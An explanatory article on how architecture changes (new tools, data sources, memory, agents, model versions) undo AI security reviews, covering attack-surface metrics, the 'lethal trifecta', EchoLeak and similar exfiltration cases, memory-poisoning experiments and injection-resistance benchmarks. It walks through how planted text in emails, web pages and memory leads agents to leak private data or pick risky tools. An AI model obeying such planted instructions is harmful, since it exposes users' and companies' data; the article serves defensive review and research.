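# Security reviews of AI systems whose architecture keeps changing

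## What is an attack surface, and what counts as an architecture change?

A security review assesses the threats to a system, its permissions and its defences, and ends in a decision to approve, limit or refuse the system. Companies have long reviewed ordinary software this way. They now also review AI systems, chiefly those in which a language model can call tools, which are functions that send an email, query a database or run code. An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools over several steps.

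Reviewers see the system as it stands on one day. If the operator later swaps in a newer model or connects a shared drive, or a supplier ships an update, an attacker may gain a route that nobody examined. The central claim in this field is that a review's findings hold only for the configuration reviewed, meaning its particular model, instructions, tools, data and permissions. This claim predates AI agents and goes back to attempts in the early 2000s to measure how exposed a copy of Windows was.

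### Three terms from software security

An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can put data into a system, take data out or make the system act. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term in nearly the same words in its glossary entry *attack surface*, and places these points on the boundary of a system or of one of its components. Examples include a login page and the inbox that an AI assistant reads.

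A trust boundary is a place where data or control passes between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. Microsoft's *Trust boundary*, a guide to drawing security diagrams, gives firewalls, connections to third-party services and administrator-only areas as examples, and says attackers target these places most. The term entered textbooks at about the time people began to measure attack surfaces. According to the Shostack + Friends Blog, it appears in the 2003 edition of *Writing Secure Code*, a standard manual, but not in the previous edition.

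A threat model is a written account of a system's parts, what an attacker could do to them and what prevents it. It is usually based on a diagram of how data flows between the parts. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends at least such a diagram, with each arrow labelled with the type of data and the protocol that carries it. Microsoft's *Chapter 3*, a guide to threat modelling from well before language models, already told developers to repeat the exercise, because no single pass finds every threat and applications rarely stay the same.

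### Counting the ways into Windows

In early 2003, Michael Howard, a security manager at Microsoft, was working with product groups that wanted to know how much more secure their next version was than the current one. He asked academics and concluded that the industry had no way to answer the question. In *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, Howard (2003) proposed a more modest measure, the number of features open to attack, whether or not any of them has a flaw.

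Michael Howard reviewed old vulnerabilities, noted which feature each attack had used, and identified 17 kinds of entry point. They include open network sockets, services that start by default, services that run with full system rights, guest accounts and files that anyone can change. Each kind has a weight from 0.1 (low threat) to 1.0 (severe threat), and the weighted count of all those present on a machine is its relative attack surface. A service that starts by default and runs with administrator rights falls under three of the 17 kinds. Using the weights later published in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing), it adds 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.1 to the total, about twice as much as an open socket, which adds 1.0.

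Howard's figures for seven configurations were these:

| Windows version | As measured | With one component added or switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4 (SP6a) | 316.9 | 597.9 (Option Pack, which installs the IIS web server) |
| Windows 2000 | 348.9 | not given; IIS is on by default |
| Windows Server 2003 | 173.9 | 188.8 (IIS 6.0) |
| Windows XP | 189.5 | 124.4 (firewall on) |

The right-hand column matters most for systems that change. Adding a web server to Windows NT 4 raised the figure by 89 per cent, while adding a redesigned one to Windows Server 2003 raised it by about 9 per cent. Some changes shrink the attack surface, as turning on a firewall did. A reviewer can therefore learn little about the size of a change from its name ("we added a web server").

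On the evidence that Howard and his co-authors had, the count tracked real attacks only loosely. The Code Red and Nimda worms were a far greater danger to NT 4 machines with the IIS web server than to those without it. When the team applied Microsoft's hardening checklist to NT 4 with IIS, the figure, now calculated from 20 kinds of entry point because they had added three, fell from 598.3 to 395.4. Machines hardened with the checklist had escaped Code Red. Many owners of infected Windows 2000 machines, including one of the three authors, had not known that they were running a web server. The paper describes part of this evidence as anecdotal, and a handful of configurations is not enough to show that the weights are right.

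The limits that Howard and colleagues put on their attack surface number are more useful today than the number itself. Their method compares two versions of one system facing the same attackers. They would not use it to compare Windows with Linux, because the entry points and threats differ. They also preferred to compare each kind of exposure separately, because a total adds up unlike things. A machine with ten open sockets and no weak accounts could score the same as one with ten weak accounts and no open sockets. Finally, they tied every figure to a given configuration of a running system, since an owner who starts with a low score and turns features on over time can end up as exposed as anyone else. This dependence on configuration is also the central point about reviewing AI systems whose architecture keeps changing.

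Another weakness Howard named is that a developer can put many functions behind a single entry point, which still counts as one. This matters for agents because an AI tool called "run command" is one item in an inventory but can do whatever the machine's command line can do.

### Damage against effort

The list of 17 was specific to Windows. *An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2005) replaced it with three categories that apply to any software, but kept the original purpose of telling whether one version is more secure than another. The usual reference is the journal version, *An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011). Its categories are methods (functions that an outsider can call or receive output from), channels (connections through which an outsider reaches the system) and data items (files and records through which an outsider can pass data in or out).

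Each item counts in proportion to the damage it allows, divided by the effort an attacker needs to reach it:

contribution of an item = damage potential ÷ effort

The measurement keeps separate sums for methods, channels and data items, which avoids adding unlike things. Suppose an analyst rates a function that can delete customer records at 6 for damage, and at 1 for effort because anyone may call it. Its contribution is damage divided by effort, which is 6. If the operator puts it behind an administrator login and the effort rises to 3, it contributes 2. It also contributes 2 if the operator instead limits it to reading records and the damage falls to 2. An architecture change can alter either rating. For example, giving an existing tool a password with more access enlarges the attack surface even if the system gains no new methods, channels or data items.

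The ratings are still judgements, and two analysts may disagree on them. This matters less when comparing versions of a system, because a consistent bias affects the ratings of both versions in the same way.

Microsoft's *Attack Surface Analyzer* automates the before-and-after comparison. The program, which reached version 1.0 in 2012 after a public beta in 2011, records a machine's security settings before and after somebody installs a piece of software, then lists the differences. Whitney's *Utility Spotlight* calls the two recordings the baseline scan and the product scan. The list includes changes to files, user accounts, services, network ports, certificates and firewall settings. Installers are worth checking because most need elevated rights, which let them change settings that nobody meant to change. Version 2.0, an open-source rewrite released in 2019, also runs on Linux and macOS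 (Redmond Magazine, *Attack Surface Analyzer 2.0 Available for Checking Software Installs*, 2019). According to Microsoft's *Attack Surface Analyzer 2.0* (2024), the company's product groups use the tool to catalogue the changes new software makes to the operating system.

A scan of this sort works when everything that matters is on the machine. In many AI systems, however, the model runs on a supplier's servers. If the supplier replaces the model, the files, ports and accounts on the customer's machine stay the same, so the comparison finds no change.

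### The parts of an AI system

A before-and-after comparison for an AI system therefore needs its own list of parts. Take an assistant that handles a company's customer email. Its *model* reads and produces text, including requests to use a tool. Its *instructions*, often called the system prompt, are standing text from the operator that sets out the assistant's role and limits. Its *harness* is the software around the model that controls the model's input, memory and available actions. The harness sends the model text, carries out the tool request that comes back, adds the result to the text and sends it all again, repeating until the task is finished. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) calls the code that runs this loop the "orchestrator".

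*Retrieval* searches a collection of documents, such as product manuals, and adds the matching passages to the model's input. *Memory* keeps information from one session to the next, such as a customer's preferred language. *Tools* let the assistant take actions, such as looking up an order, sending a reply or issuing a refund. *Credentials* are the passwords, keys and tokens the tools use, and they limit what a tool can reach, however the model words its request. *Other agents*, such as a separate agent that books couriers, may give the assistant tasks or take tasks from it.

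Many tools now come from outside the company that runs the assistant. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that AI applications use to find and call tools offered by separate programs, called MCP servers. An MCP server supplies a description of each tool, which the model reads to know when to use it. Connecting a server therefore brings in text from another party as well as functions, and creates a new trust boundary.

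Text matters here because of prompt injection, which Wibowo and Polyzos define as input that tricks a model into disregarding its original instructions, possibly leading to stolen data or unauthorised tool use. The attacker may type the input directly or, in *indirect* prompt injection, hide it in content that the model will read while working, such as a web page or an email. Howard could list the entry points of Windows by looking at sockets and accounts, but a list for an agent has to include every source of text that reaches the model, even one that nobody thought of as an input.

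Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides the system more finely, sorting 116 papers into seven layers that run from the underlying model up through memory and tools to outside suppliers and the rules for human oversight. Chu also takes as a premise, without measuring it, that every design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot enlarges the attack surface. This is a sound rule of thumb, but the increase can be large or slight depending on how carefully developers build the new part, as Howard's two web servers illustrate.

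### Who makes the change

An architecture change is any change to an AI system's model, instructions, tools, memory, data sources, permissions or connections. New input, such as a message in an inbox the assistant already reads, is ordinary use and does not count, but connecting a second inbox does. It is most useful to sort changes by who makes them, because that largely determines whether anyone will think to ask for a review.

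Operators make some architecture changes deliberately, as when a company gives its email assistant access to the staff calendar so that it can book appointments. There is usually a ticket or a line of configuration recording the change. A review process built for ordinary software can catch such a change if people follow the process, though a calendar link may seem too trivial to report.

Suppliers make other changes. For example, the firm that hosts the model installs a newer version under the same name, or the owner of an MCP server rewrites a tool's description. If the supplier does not tell the user, this is a silent change, and it does not appear in the operator's own records.

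The system makes the remaining changes to itself, and these have no close parallel in Howard's Windows. For example, a customer writes that invoices should go to a new address from now on, and the assistant saves the sentence to memory and acts on it next month. Or a coding agent works out how to deploy a website, saves the steps as a skill (a stored procedure that it can load later) and follows them the next time. Neither the operator nor a supplier has changed anything, but the harness will give the model the saved text in later sessions, where it can steer behaviour much as the operator's instructions do. That is why a saved memory, unlike an incoming email, counts as an architecture change. Chu describes how a doctored document, found in a routine web search, can corrupt an agent's memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. Wibowo and Polyzos recommend treating every memory store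 as a trust boundary, with controls on what goes in and checks on what comes out.

A system can also lose instructions by itself. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness has to cut something when a conversation exceeds the limit. Wibowo and Polyzos point out that the safety instructions at the beginning may be cut, and that an attacker can cause this deliberately with a long, harmless-looking chat. The system is then no longer running the configuration that the reviewers approved, perhaps an hour into the session.

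A review's findings may still hold after the architecture changes. The reviewers may have established that the email assistant cannot issue refunds without a human's approval, and adding a calendar link may not affect that. But until someone shows that the finding still holds, it is established only for the old configuration and is a reasonable guess for the new one.

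## How does adding a tool, a data source or a memory enlarge the attack surface?

A new tool usually leaves the rest of a system unchanged, but it can increase what an attacker's text can affect. A language model reads everything the harness gives it as one text, and an attacker who can place a sentence anywhere in that text may be able to use whatever the model can use. The risk of a new connection therefore depends heavily on what the operator has already connected.

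### How an indirect prompt injection works

The email assistant from the previous section answers customers, looks up orders and sends replies. An attack on it runs in four steps:

1. *Hostile text enters.* An attacker writes to the support address with a routine question about a delivery. Further down, the email contains a request for a list of recent customers and their addresses, worded like company procedure.
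2. *The model reads it in the same stream as its instructions.* The harness joins the operator's instructions, the email and any passages from the product manuals into one text and sends it to the model.
3. *The model calls a tool.* It produces a request to the order database. The assistant has permission to make such requests, so the harness carries this one out with the company's credentials.
4. *Data leaves.* The harness adds the list to the model's input, the model copies it into a reply, and the email tool sends the reply to the attacker.

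The attacker needs no password and no flaw in the database or the email program. The weakness is in step 2. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models cannot reliably judge an instruction by its origin, because everything reaches them as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). He says a model is very likely, but not certain, to obey the attacker's instruction, since its response to the same text can vary between runs.

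Attacks can also arrive by routes other than email. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a coding assistant with web access and a command line. A user asks it to find a popular Python project and set it up. The project's introductory file includes an instruction for AI systems to download and run a program. If the harness passes the file to the model unmarked and lets the model use the command line freely, the attacker's program runs on the user's machine.

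Dehghantanha advises treating the model as an untrusted author of code and checking its output before anything executes. nccdavid (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, an analysis for the security firm NCC Group, had gone further and advised designers to treat the model as a potential attacker, with no access to anything they would deny an attacker. Taken literally, that would forbid an assistant that reads strangers' emails and looks up orders, so the advice is more useful as a way to list what is exposed. A reviewer should assume that anyone whose text the model reads can reach whatever the model can reach.

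### The lethal trifecta

An attacker can steal data through an AI agent if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and has a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. If any of the three is missing, the theft fails. For example, an attacker may still trick an assistant that can't send data out, but the data stays inside the company.

A single tool can give a model more than one of three risky capabilities, which are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. A tool that reads a mailbox gives access to private data and exposes the model to untrusted content, because strangers can write to the mailbox. Willison's example of a tool with all three is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues (problem reports that anyone can file), read private code, and create pull requests (proposed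 code changes) that carried the private material out.

Ways for data to leave the system are the hardest of the three to list. Willison includes any tool that can make a web request, even just to load an image or offer the user a link. A web address can contain data, which the server's owner can read in the log of incoming requests.

Filters that look for hostile text help, but they leave the entry point open. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. At that rate, if the filter's misses are independent, an attacker who sends twenty differently worded emails has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰).

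Willison lists fourteen earlier cases of this kind of theft in well-known products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which the data left. Vendors can do this for products they control, but an operator who combines tools from several makers has to do it alone. Willison criticizes MCP for encouraging such combinations.

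The trifecta covers data theft but not other harms. An attacker who wants a refund needs only a hostile email and an assistant with a refund tool, and no private data has to leave the system.

### Counting the paths

A reviewer can use the trifecta to decide whether data theft is possible, then count theft paths to see how much a new part adds to the attack surface. Each path combines one untrusted source, one private store and one way to send data out.

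Suppose the email assistant reads two untrusted sources, incoming email and the customer reviews on the company's website. It can open two private stores, past correspondence and the order database. It can send data out only by email. That gives an attacker 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 possible paths for stealing data.

The operator then adds a web tool so that the assistant can check couriers' tracking pages. Web pages become a third untrusted source. Requesting a page also gives data a second way out, because the address can carry it. The count triples to 3 × 2 × 2 = 12.

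Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, claim that an agent's attack surface grows with the product of the additions rather than their sum. They give no count, but illustrate the claim with a file reader and an email sender, which are each harmless alone but can leak files together. The email assistant only partly supports the claim. The number of paths multiplies across the three roles, but each addition within a role adds a fixed number. With no web tool, each further untrusted source adds two paths (4, 6, 8). A calculator adds none. An assistant with no way to send data out has no theft paths, however many sources it reads, so adding the first such way matters more than adding any number of inputs.

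The number of paths an addition creates also depends on what is already connected. Connecting a third private store, such as the staff calendar, to the original assistant raises the number of paths from 4 to 6. If the web tool has already been added, the same connection raises it from 12 to 18. This is one reason why updates that reviewers approve separately can be unsafe together.

These figures are upper bounds because permissions can close paths. The table below applies three limits one after another. It counts a path only if the attacker obtains somebody else's data, and assumes the attacker controls only one source.

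| Limits in force | Paths without the web tool | Paths with the web tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 12 |
| Replies go only to the customer who wrote in | 2 | 8 |
| In addition, the order lookup returns only that customer's orders | 1 | 6 |
| In addition, the correspondence search returns only that customer's emails | 0 | 4 |

The limit on replies closes the paths that start from a review, because whoever planted the review does not receive the reply. With all three limits in place, an attacker who writes in can obtain only their own data, and a security reviewer could correctly report that no theft path remains. Adding the web tool then opens four theft paths, even though all three limits still apply. While the assistant is serving an honest customer, a hostile review or web page can lead it to put that customer's orders or emails into a request to the attacker's website. The damage is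 smaller than before, because each attack exposes one customer rather than the whole database, but the security reviewer's finding is no longer correct.

The credentials or the tool's own code must enforce limits like these, because the model may follow an attacker's text over a sentence in the system prompt.

New data sources need a little more care than new tools, because the same source can count twice. A shared drive where outside suppliers can leave files is both an untrusted source and a private store, so connecting it to the original assistant gives 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 paths. A reviewer needs to ask who may read the source and also who can write to it, which may include other customers. In nccdavid's example, an application summarises forum threads, and one user's post can affect the summary another user receives. Dehghantanha adds that a search may return documents the person asking has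 no right to open, if the operator has not copied the access rules into the search index. The private store is then larger than the operator believes.

The count treats every path as equally serious, so it cannot replace the weighing of damage against effort described in the previous section. It is also an upper bound only if the list of sources, stores and ways out is complete.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant built into Outlook, Teams and the Office programs. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal a company's data through Copilot by sending an employee one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

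*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Itay Ravia, 2025) explains that when an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the company's data through a service called Microsoft Graph. The search covers the employee's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, so a stranger's email could enter the model's input next to internal documents.

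Copilot could not send email, so the data had to leave another way, which Reddy and Gujral (2025) trace in *EchoLeak*. Copilot's answers could include images, and the program displaying an answer loaded them automatically. Microsoft allowed images only from a list of approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Teams service that fetched previews of web content and would request any outside address it received.

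The complete chain connected six things. The attacker's email sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question and the search retrieved it. Copilot read the email together with internal material and, following the email's instructions, wrote an answer that included an image address containing sensitive data. The employee's program tried to load the image through Teams, which passed the request, including the data, to the attacker's server. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee didn't click on anything.

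The path count shows how a review could have missed it. A reviewer working from a list of Copilot's tools would have found one untrusted source (outside email), five private stores and no way to send anything out, so 1 × 5 × 0 = 0 paths. Adding image loading to the list makes the count 1 × 5 × 1 = 5. The missing item combined an ordinary feature of the display program with a preview service in a chat product, neither of which looks like part of an AI system.

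Microsoft used a classifier to screen incoming text for injections, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and the list of approved domains to restrict where images could load from. Each defence protected one boundary, and the researchers found a way past all three.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and both companies made the flaw public on 11 June. According to Ravia, customers' administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

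EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that an integration can create a path for data theft in a widely used product, but it doesn't indicate how often criminals use such paths. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which a prompt injection caused concrete data theft in a live system. That claim is somewhat too strong, because Willison's earlier cases also involved live products, and EchoLeak, like them, was a demonstration by researchers. According to Ravia, EchoLeak differed from those cases because the victim did not have to point the assistant at hostile material or click on anything.

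ShadowLeak, which researchers reported in June 2025, used a similar path through ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to Gmail and the web. Invisible text in an email led the agent to search the inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and browsers might see nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025.

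Microsoft 365 Copilot had another such flaw a year after EchoLeak. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), three linked bugs in Copilot's Enterprise Search. They could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files once a user clicked a crafted link on a genuine Microsoft domain. Closing one path in a product with this many connections does not ensure that the others are secure.

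### What memory adds

In the attacks so far, hostile text, private data and a way to send data out (the "lethal trifecta") were all present in one session. Memory lets an attack span several sessions. The assistant may read a hostile email on Monday, when it has no access to the order database, and save a sentence from it as a customer preference. On Thursday, a session with access to the database loads that sentence. A reviewer who checks each session for the lethal trifecta would pass both.

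Dehghantanha classifies attacks partly by how long they last. A hostile web page that the model reads affects one session. A planted document lasts as long as it stays in the search index, and misuse of a cloud service lasts as long as the access token works. An entry in memory lasts until somebody deletes it, and it may be hard to find. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine an assistant that has stored the "fact" that refunds of a certain type need no review. The entry looks like any other, and the losses build up over many cases.

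Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, measured how strongly a stored instruction affects an agent's later work. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in LangChain and LlamaIndex, two common toolkits for building agents. They took 36 real tools from each toolkit and paired a safe version of each tool with a risky one, whose description labelled it as harmful. The agent was to prefer the safe version by default. The researchers then wrote one instruction into the agent's memory, in effect telling it to always use the risky version. They cleared the conversation so that only the memory remained, and gave the agent an ordinary task.

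With an empty memory, or one that held only harmless entries, the agents never chose the risky tool. With the hostile entry, they chose it in 97.2 to 100 per cent of trials, depending on model and toolkit. In a separate test, the hostile entry changed the order of steps in 52.8 to 69.4 per cent of trials, for instance by putting a transfer before the audit that should precede it. The effect on tool choice lasted more than 30 rounds, and it returned after the researchers corrected the agent in writing, because the entry was still in memory.

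Some follow-up tests were closer to real use. Adding 100 harmless entries reduced the success rate only slightly, to between 91.7 and 100 per cent. Having the agent summarise a conversation before saving it reduced the rate more, to between 61.1 and 63.9 per cent, because the summary sometimes dropped the hostile instruction. Whenever the instruction survived, the attack succeeded.

The researchers also tried a defence. They kept the developer's rules and the user's preferences in separate memories and told the model that the rules take priority. These are the success rates for the attack on tool choice, in per cent:

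| Toolkit and memory | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, single memory | 100 | 97.2 | 100 |
| LangChain, separate memories with priority rule | 8.3 | 2.8 | 63.9 |
| LlamaIndex, single memory | 97.2 | 100 | 100 |
| LlamaIndex, separate memories with priority rule | 5.6 | 58.3 | 100 |

With the same defence in place, the attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always failed in LangChain but succeeded more than half the time in LlamaIndex. A reviewer who tested the defence in one toolkit and assumed the result applied to the other would have been badly wrong. This is unusually direct evidence that a finding holds only for the configuration reviewed.

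The near-perfect success rates call for some caution. Xu and colleagues used a prompt written to put the hostile entry into memory, so they did not measure how often an email or web page would do so. The default instructions also told the agent to prioritise stored preferences. Removing that wording lowered the rate only to 94.4 per cent for two of the models, but an agent with a memory is still meant to follow stored preferences, and "always use tool X" could be a genuine one. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The experiment does establish that the agent will probably follow a hostile instruction once it is in memory and the harness retrieves it.

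In the path count, memory is a private store, because it holds what customers have told the assistant, and also an untrusted source if hostile text can get into it. Adding memory to the assistant that has the web tool, before any limits are applied, gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 paths.

### What other agents add

When one agent hands work to another, hostile text can travel with the request, and later agents can treat it as more authoritative than its source warrants. Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional government office that handles citizens' complaints. A citizen attaches a file containing an instruction to issue a refund of 5,000 rupees. One agent reads the file and summarises the case. A department agent finds the refund in the summary but cannot tell that it came from the attachment rather than an official. It asks an action agent to pay, which complies because the request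 came from another agent.

Computer security has long called this the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. With several agents, there can be several deputies in a row. Summaries make the problem worse because they keep the attacker's instruction but drop its origin, so it reaches the next agent looking like an internal request.

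Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a 2025 attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's AI programming environment. A web page posing as an integration guide contained hostile instructions in one-pixel type. The main agent read the page, collected passwords and code from the user's workspace, and used a second agent that operated a browser to send them to a malicious site. As in the path count, the web was both the entry and the exit, and the second agent provided the exit.

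To show how the risk builds up along a chain, Darapaneni and colleagues use a small model. Suppose that at each handoff there is a probability ε that one agent asks the next for more than it has authority to ask, whether because of an injected instruction, a misunderstanding or careless configuration. If no one checks, the probability that the final action lies outside the original authority after *k* handoffs is

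P = 1 − (1 − ε)^k

With ε at 8 per cent, P is 8.0 per cent after one handoff, 22.1 per cent after three and 48.7 per cent after eight. If a check at each handoff catches 95 per cent of excessive requests, P after eight handoffs drops to 3.2 per cent.

This result is a calculation, not an experiment, and the 8 and 95 per cent are assumed values that Darapaneni and colleagues call illustrative. A simulation of 20,000 tasks for each chain length agreed with the formula, but it used the same assumptions, so it confirms only the arithmetic. The model also assumes that handoffs are independent, which is false when a single attacker's text passes down the whole chain. The result still supports the conclusion that risk accumulates across unchecked handoffs, but not its size.

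Measured values would be better, but research has concentrated on attacks on what the model reads, such as prompt injection. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that about two thirds dealt mainly with such attacks. Only four (4.7 per cent) dealt mainly with what the agent then does, including misuse of tools and escape from restricted environments. Hossain and colleagues attribute the insecurity of agents to weak isolation between their parts, which lets a flaw in one spread to others.

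The email assistant can pass work to an agent that books couriers. If that agent can read the company's delivery addresses and send messages to courier firms, it adds one more store of private data and one more way for data to leave. Together with the web tool and the memory, this raises the upper bound, before any limits, to 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 paths. The operator may have only given the assistant permission to contact the courier agent, so an inventory of the assistant's own tools and data would miss both additions.

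## Does replacing or retraining the model undo earlier security tests?

Replacing the model changes how often an attack along an open path succeeds, but not the number of paths counted in the previous section, because the untrusted sources, private stores and ways out stay the same. Findings that don't depend on the model still hold. For example, if the order lookup itself returns only one customer's orders, it does so whichever model calls it. But if reviewers found that the assistant ignored 98 of 100 planted instructions, that result applies only to the model they tested, and its replacement may ignore more or fewer.

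### Resistance is learned

Models cannot reliably tell an operator's instructions from a stranger's, so developers train them to disregard instructions in emails, web pages and tool results. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one method, in which the company trained a model to attack its other models so that it could find and fix weaknesses before wide release. Models of similar ability can differ widely in how well they resist such instructions, because resistance depends on the attacks used in training and on the developer's methods.

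Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, measured the differences between models through a public competition on the platform of Gray Swan, an AI security company. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In each scenario, they planted text in one place, such as an email or a code comment, and tried to make the agent take a specific harmful action, usually without mentioning the action in its final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

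A model's general ability did not reliably predict its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85 per cent on a set of hard science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8 per cent against Kimi K2. Across the models, the correlation between science score and attack success was −0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models.

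The researchers also took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on others. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. A company that moves from Qwen to Opus and repeats its old attacks will probably get an excellent score, but that score is little evidence of how well Opus resists attacks designed for it.

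Security also depends on the harness. The memory defence in the previous section protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one toolkit and failed more than half the time in another. A single setting can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives test results with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons before it acts. Switching this mode on cut the success rate of attacks from 17.44 to 7.03 per cent in coding tasks without other safeguards, but raised it from 17.8 to 31.5 per cent in a web browser. An operator who turns thinking off to save money therefore changes the system's security, and needs to test whether the change makes attacks more or less likely to succeed.

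### A new model version

The table uses Anthropic's cards to compare three successive models, giving the percentage of attack attempts that succeeded with extended thinking on. Shade, a Gray Swan program that refines its attacks as it goes, made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 scenarios in which the model controlled a screen. In the browser test, the models faced attacks from professional testers, with 10 attempts at each of 129 scenarios. The Opus 5 figures come from that model's card.

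| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, no safeguards | 2.34 | 7.03 | 0.56 |
| Coding, with safeguards | 0.43 | 2.09 | 0.18 |
| Screen control, no safeguards | 0.46 | 7.14 | 0.54 |
| Screen control, with safeguards | 0.61 | 5.11 | 0.25 |
| Browser, no safeguards | 40.0 | 31.5 | 3.70 |
| Browser, with safeguards | 4.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The safeguards are mainly probes, small detectors that look for signs of an injection before the model acts. For the Opus 5 browser figure, they also include a filter that blocks dangerous tool calls.

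Replacing Opus 4.7 with the newer Opus 4.8 tripled the attack success rate in coding and multiplied it by about 15 in screen control. The exact size of the screen control increase is uncertain because there were only 14 scenarios, but at least one attack succeeded in 7 of them against Opus 4.8, compared with 1 against Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 did better in the browser, but the testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, which favours Opus 4.8.

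Anthropic reported the decline and said that its safeguards close the gap in practice. Its figures support this only for the browser. With safeguards on, attacks still succeeded nearly five times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 4.7 in coding, and eight times as often in screen control. Anthropic considers the coding result a better balance between resistance and false alarms. That balance may suit many customers, but one that had approved Opus 4.7 because of its screen-control results would need to decide again.

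Resistance to browser attacks also fell in Mythos, Anthropic's more capable line. Without safeguards, these attacks succeeded 5.9 per cent of the time against Mythos Preview and 29.7 per cent against its successor, Mythos 5. The comparison is approximate because the figures come from separate system cards and the later test ran inside Anthropic's Cowork product, although Opus 4.8 has the same score in both cards. In its summary for Mythos 5, Anthropic called the model broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on attacks against agents, so a customer who read only the summary would not expect the change. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no browser attack on Mythos 5 succeeded.

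The Opus 5 card also reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark that covers models from other developers. It uses 1,130 attacks, which Gray Swan and its partners chose because they worked on several models. Within 15 attempts, an attacker had a 20.8 per cent chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the next generation, the chance was 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol (the most capable), 30.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. A customer who moved from GPT-5.5 to Luna would have about doubled their risk on this test. The chance for Opus 5 was 2.0 per cent. The Claude models were tested without extra safeguards, while the others were tested through public services that may include some.

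OpenAI's own indirect-injection tests rank its three models in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average attack success rates of 3.77 per cent for Sol, 3.32 per cent for Terra and 2.94 per cent for Luna. The choice of attacks can evidently reverse a ranking. Shade has a known bias of this kind. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that Shade's attacker trained against Claude models, so readers should be cautious when comparing its results across developers.

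Many customers have had less evidence than this. When VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Opus 4.8 and its rivals, Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of use and OpenAI for one, while Google had published none for Gemini 3. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests on new releases, now provides some of the missing results. In its injection test, the success rate within 15 attacks ranged from 2.3 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

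### Can an upgrade reduce the risk?

Replacing or retraining the model often undoes earlier security tests. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded 50.7 per cent of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.93 per cent of the time against Sonnet 5. Opus 4.8 had lost some resistance to attacks in coding and screen control, and Opus 5 more than regained it in coding and nearly regained it in screen control. The attacks that Dziemian and colleagues replayed succeeded 16 per cent of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 45 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, although participants had developed some of those attacks against the older model and none against the newer one.

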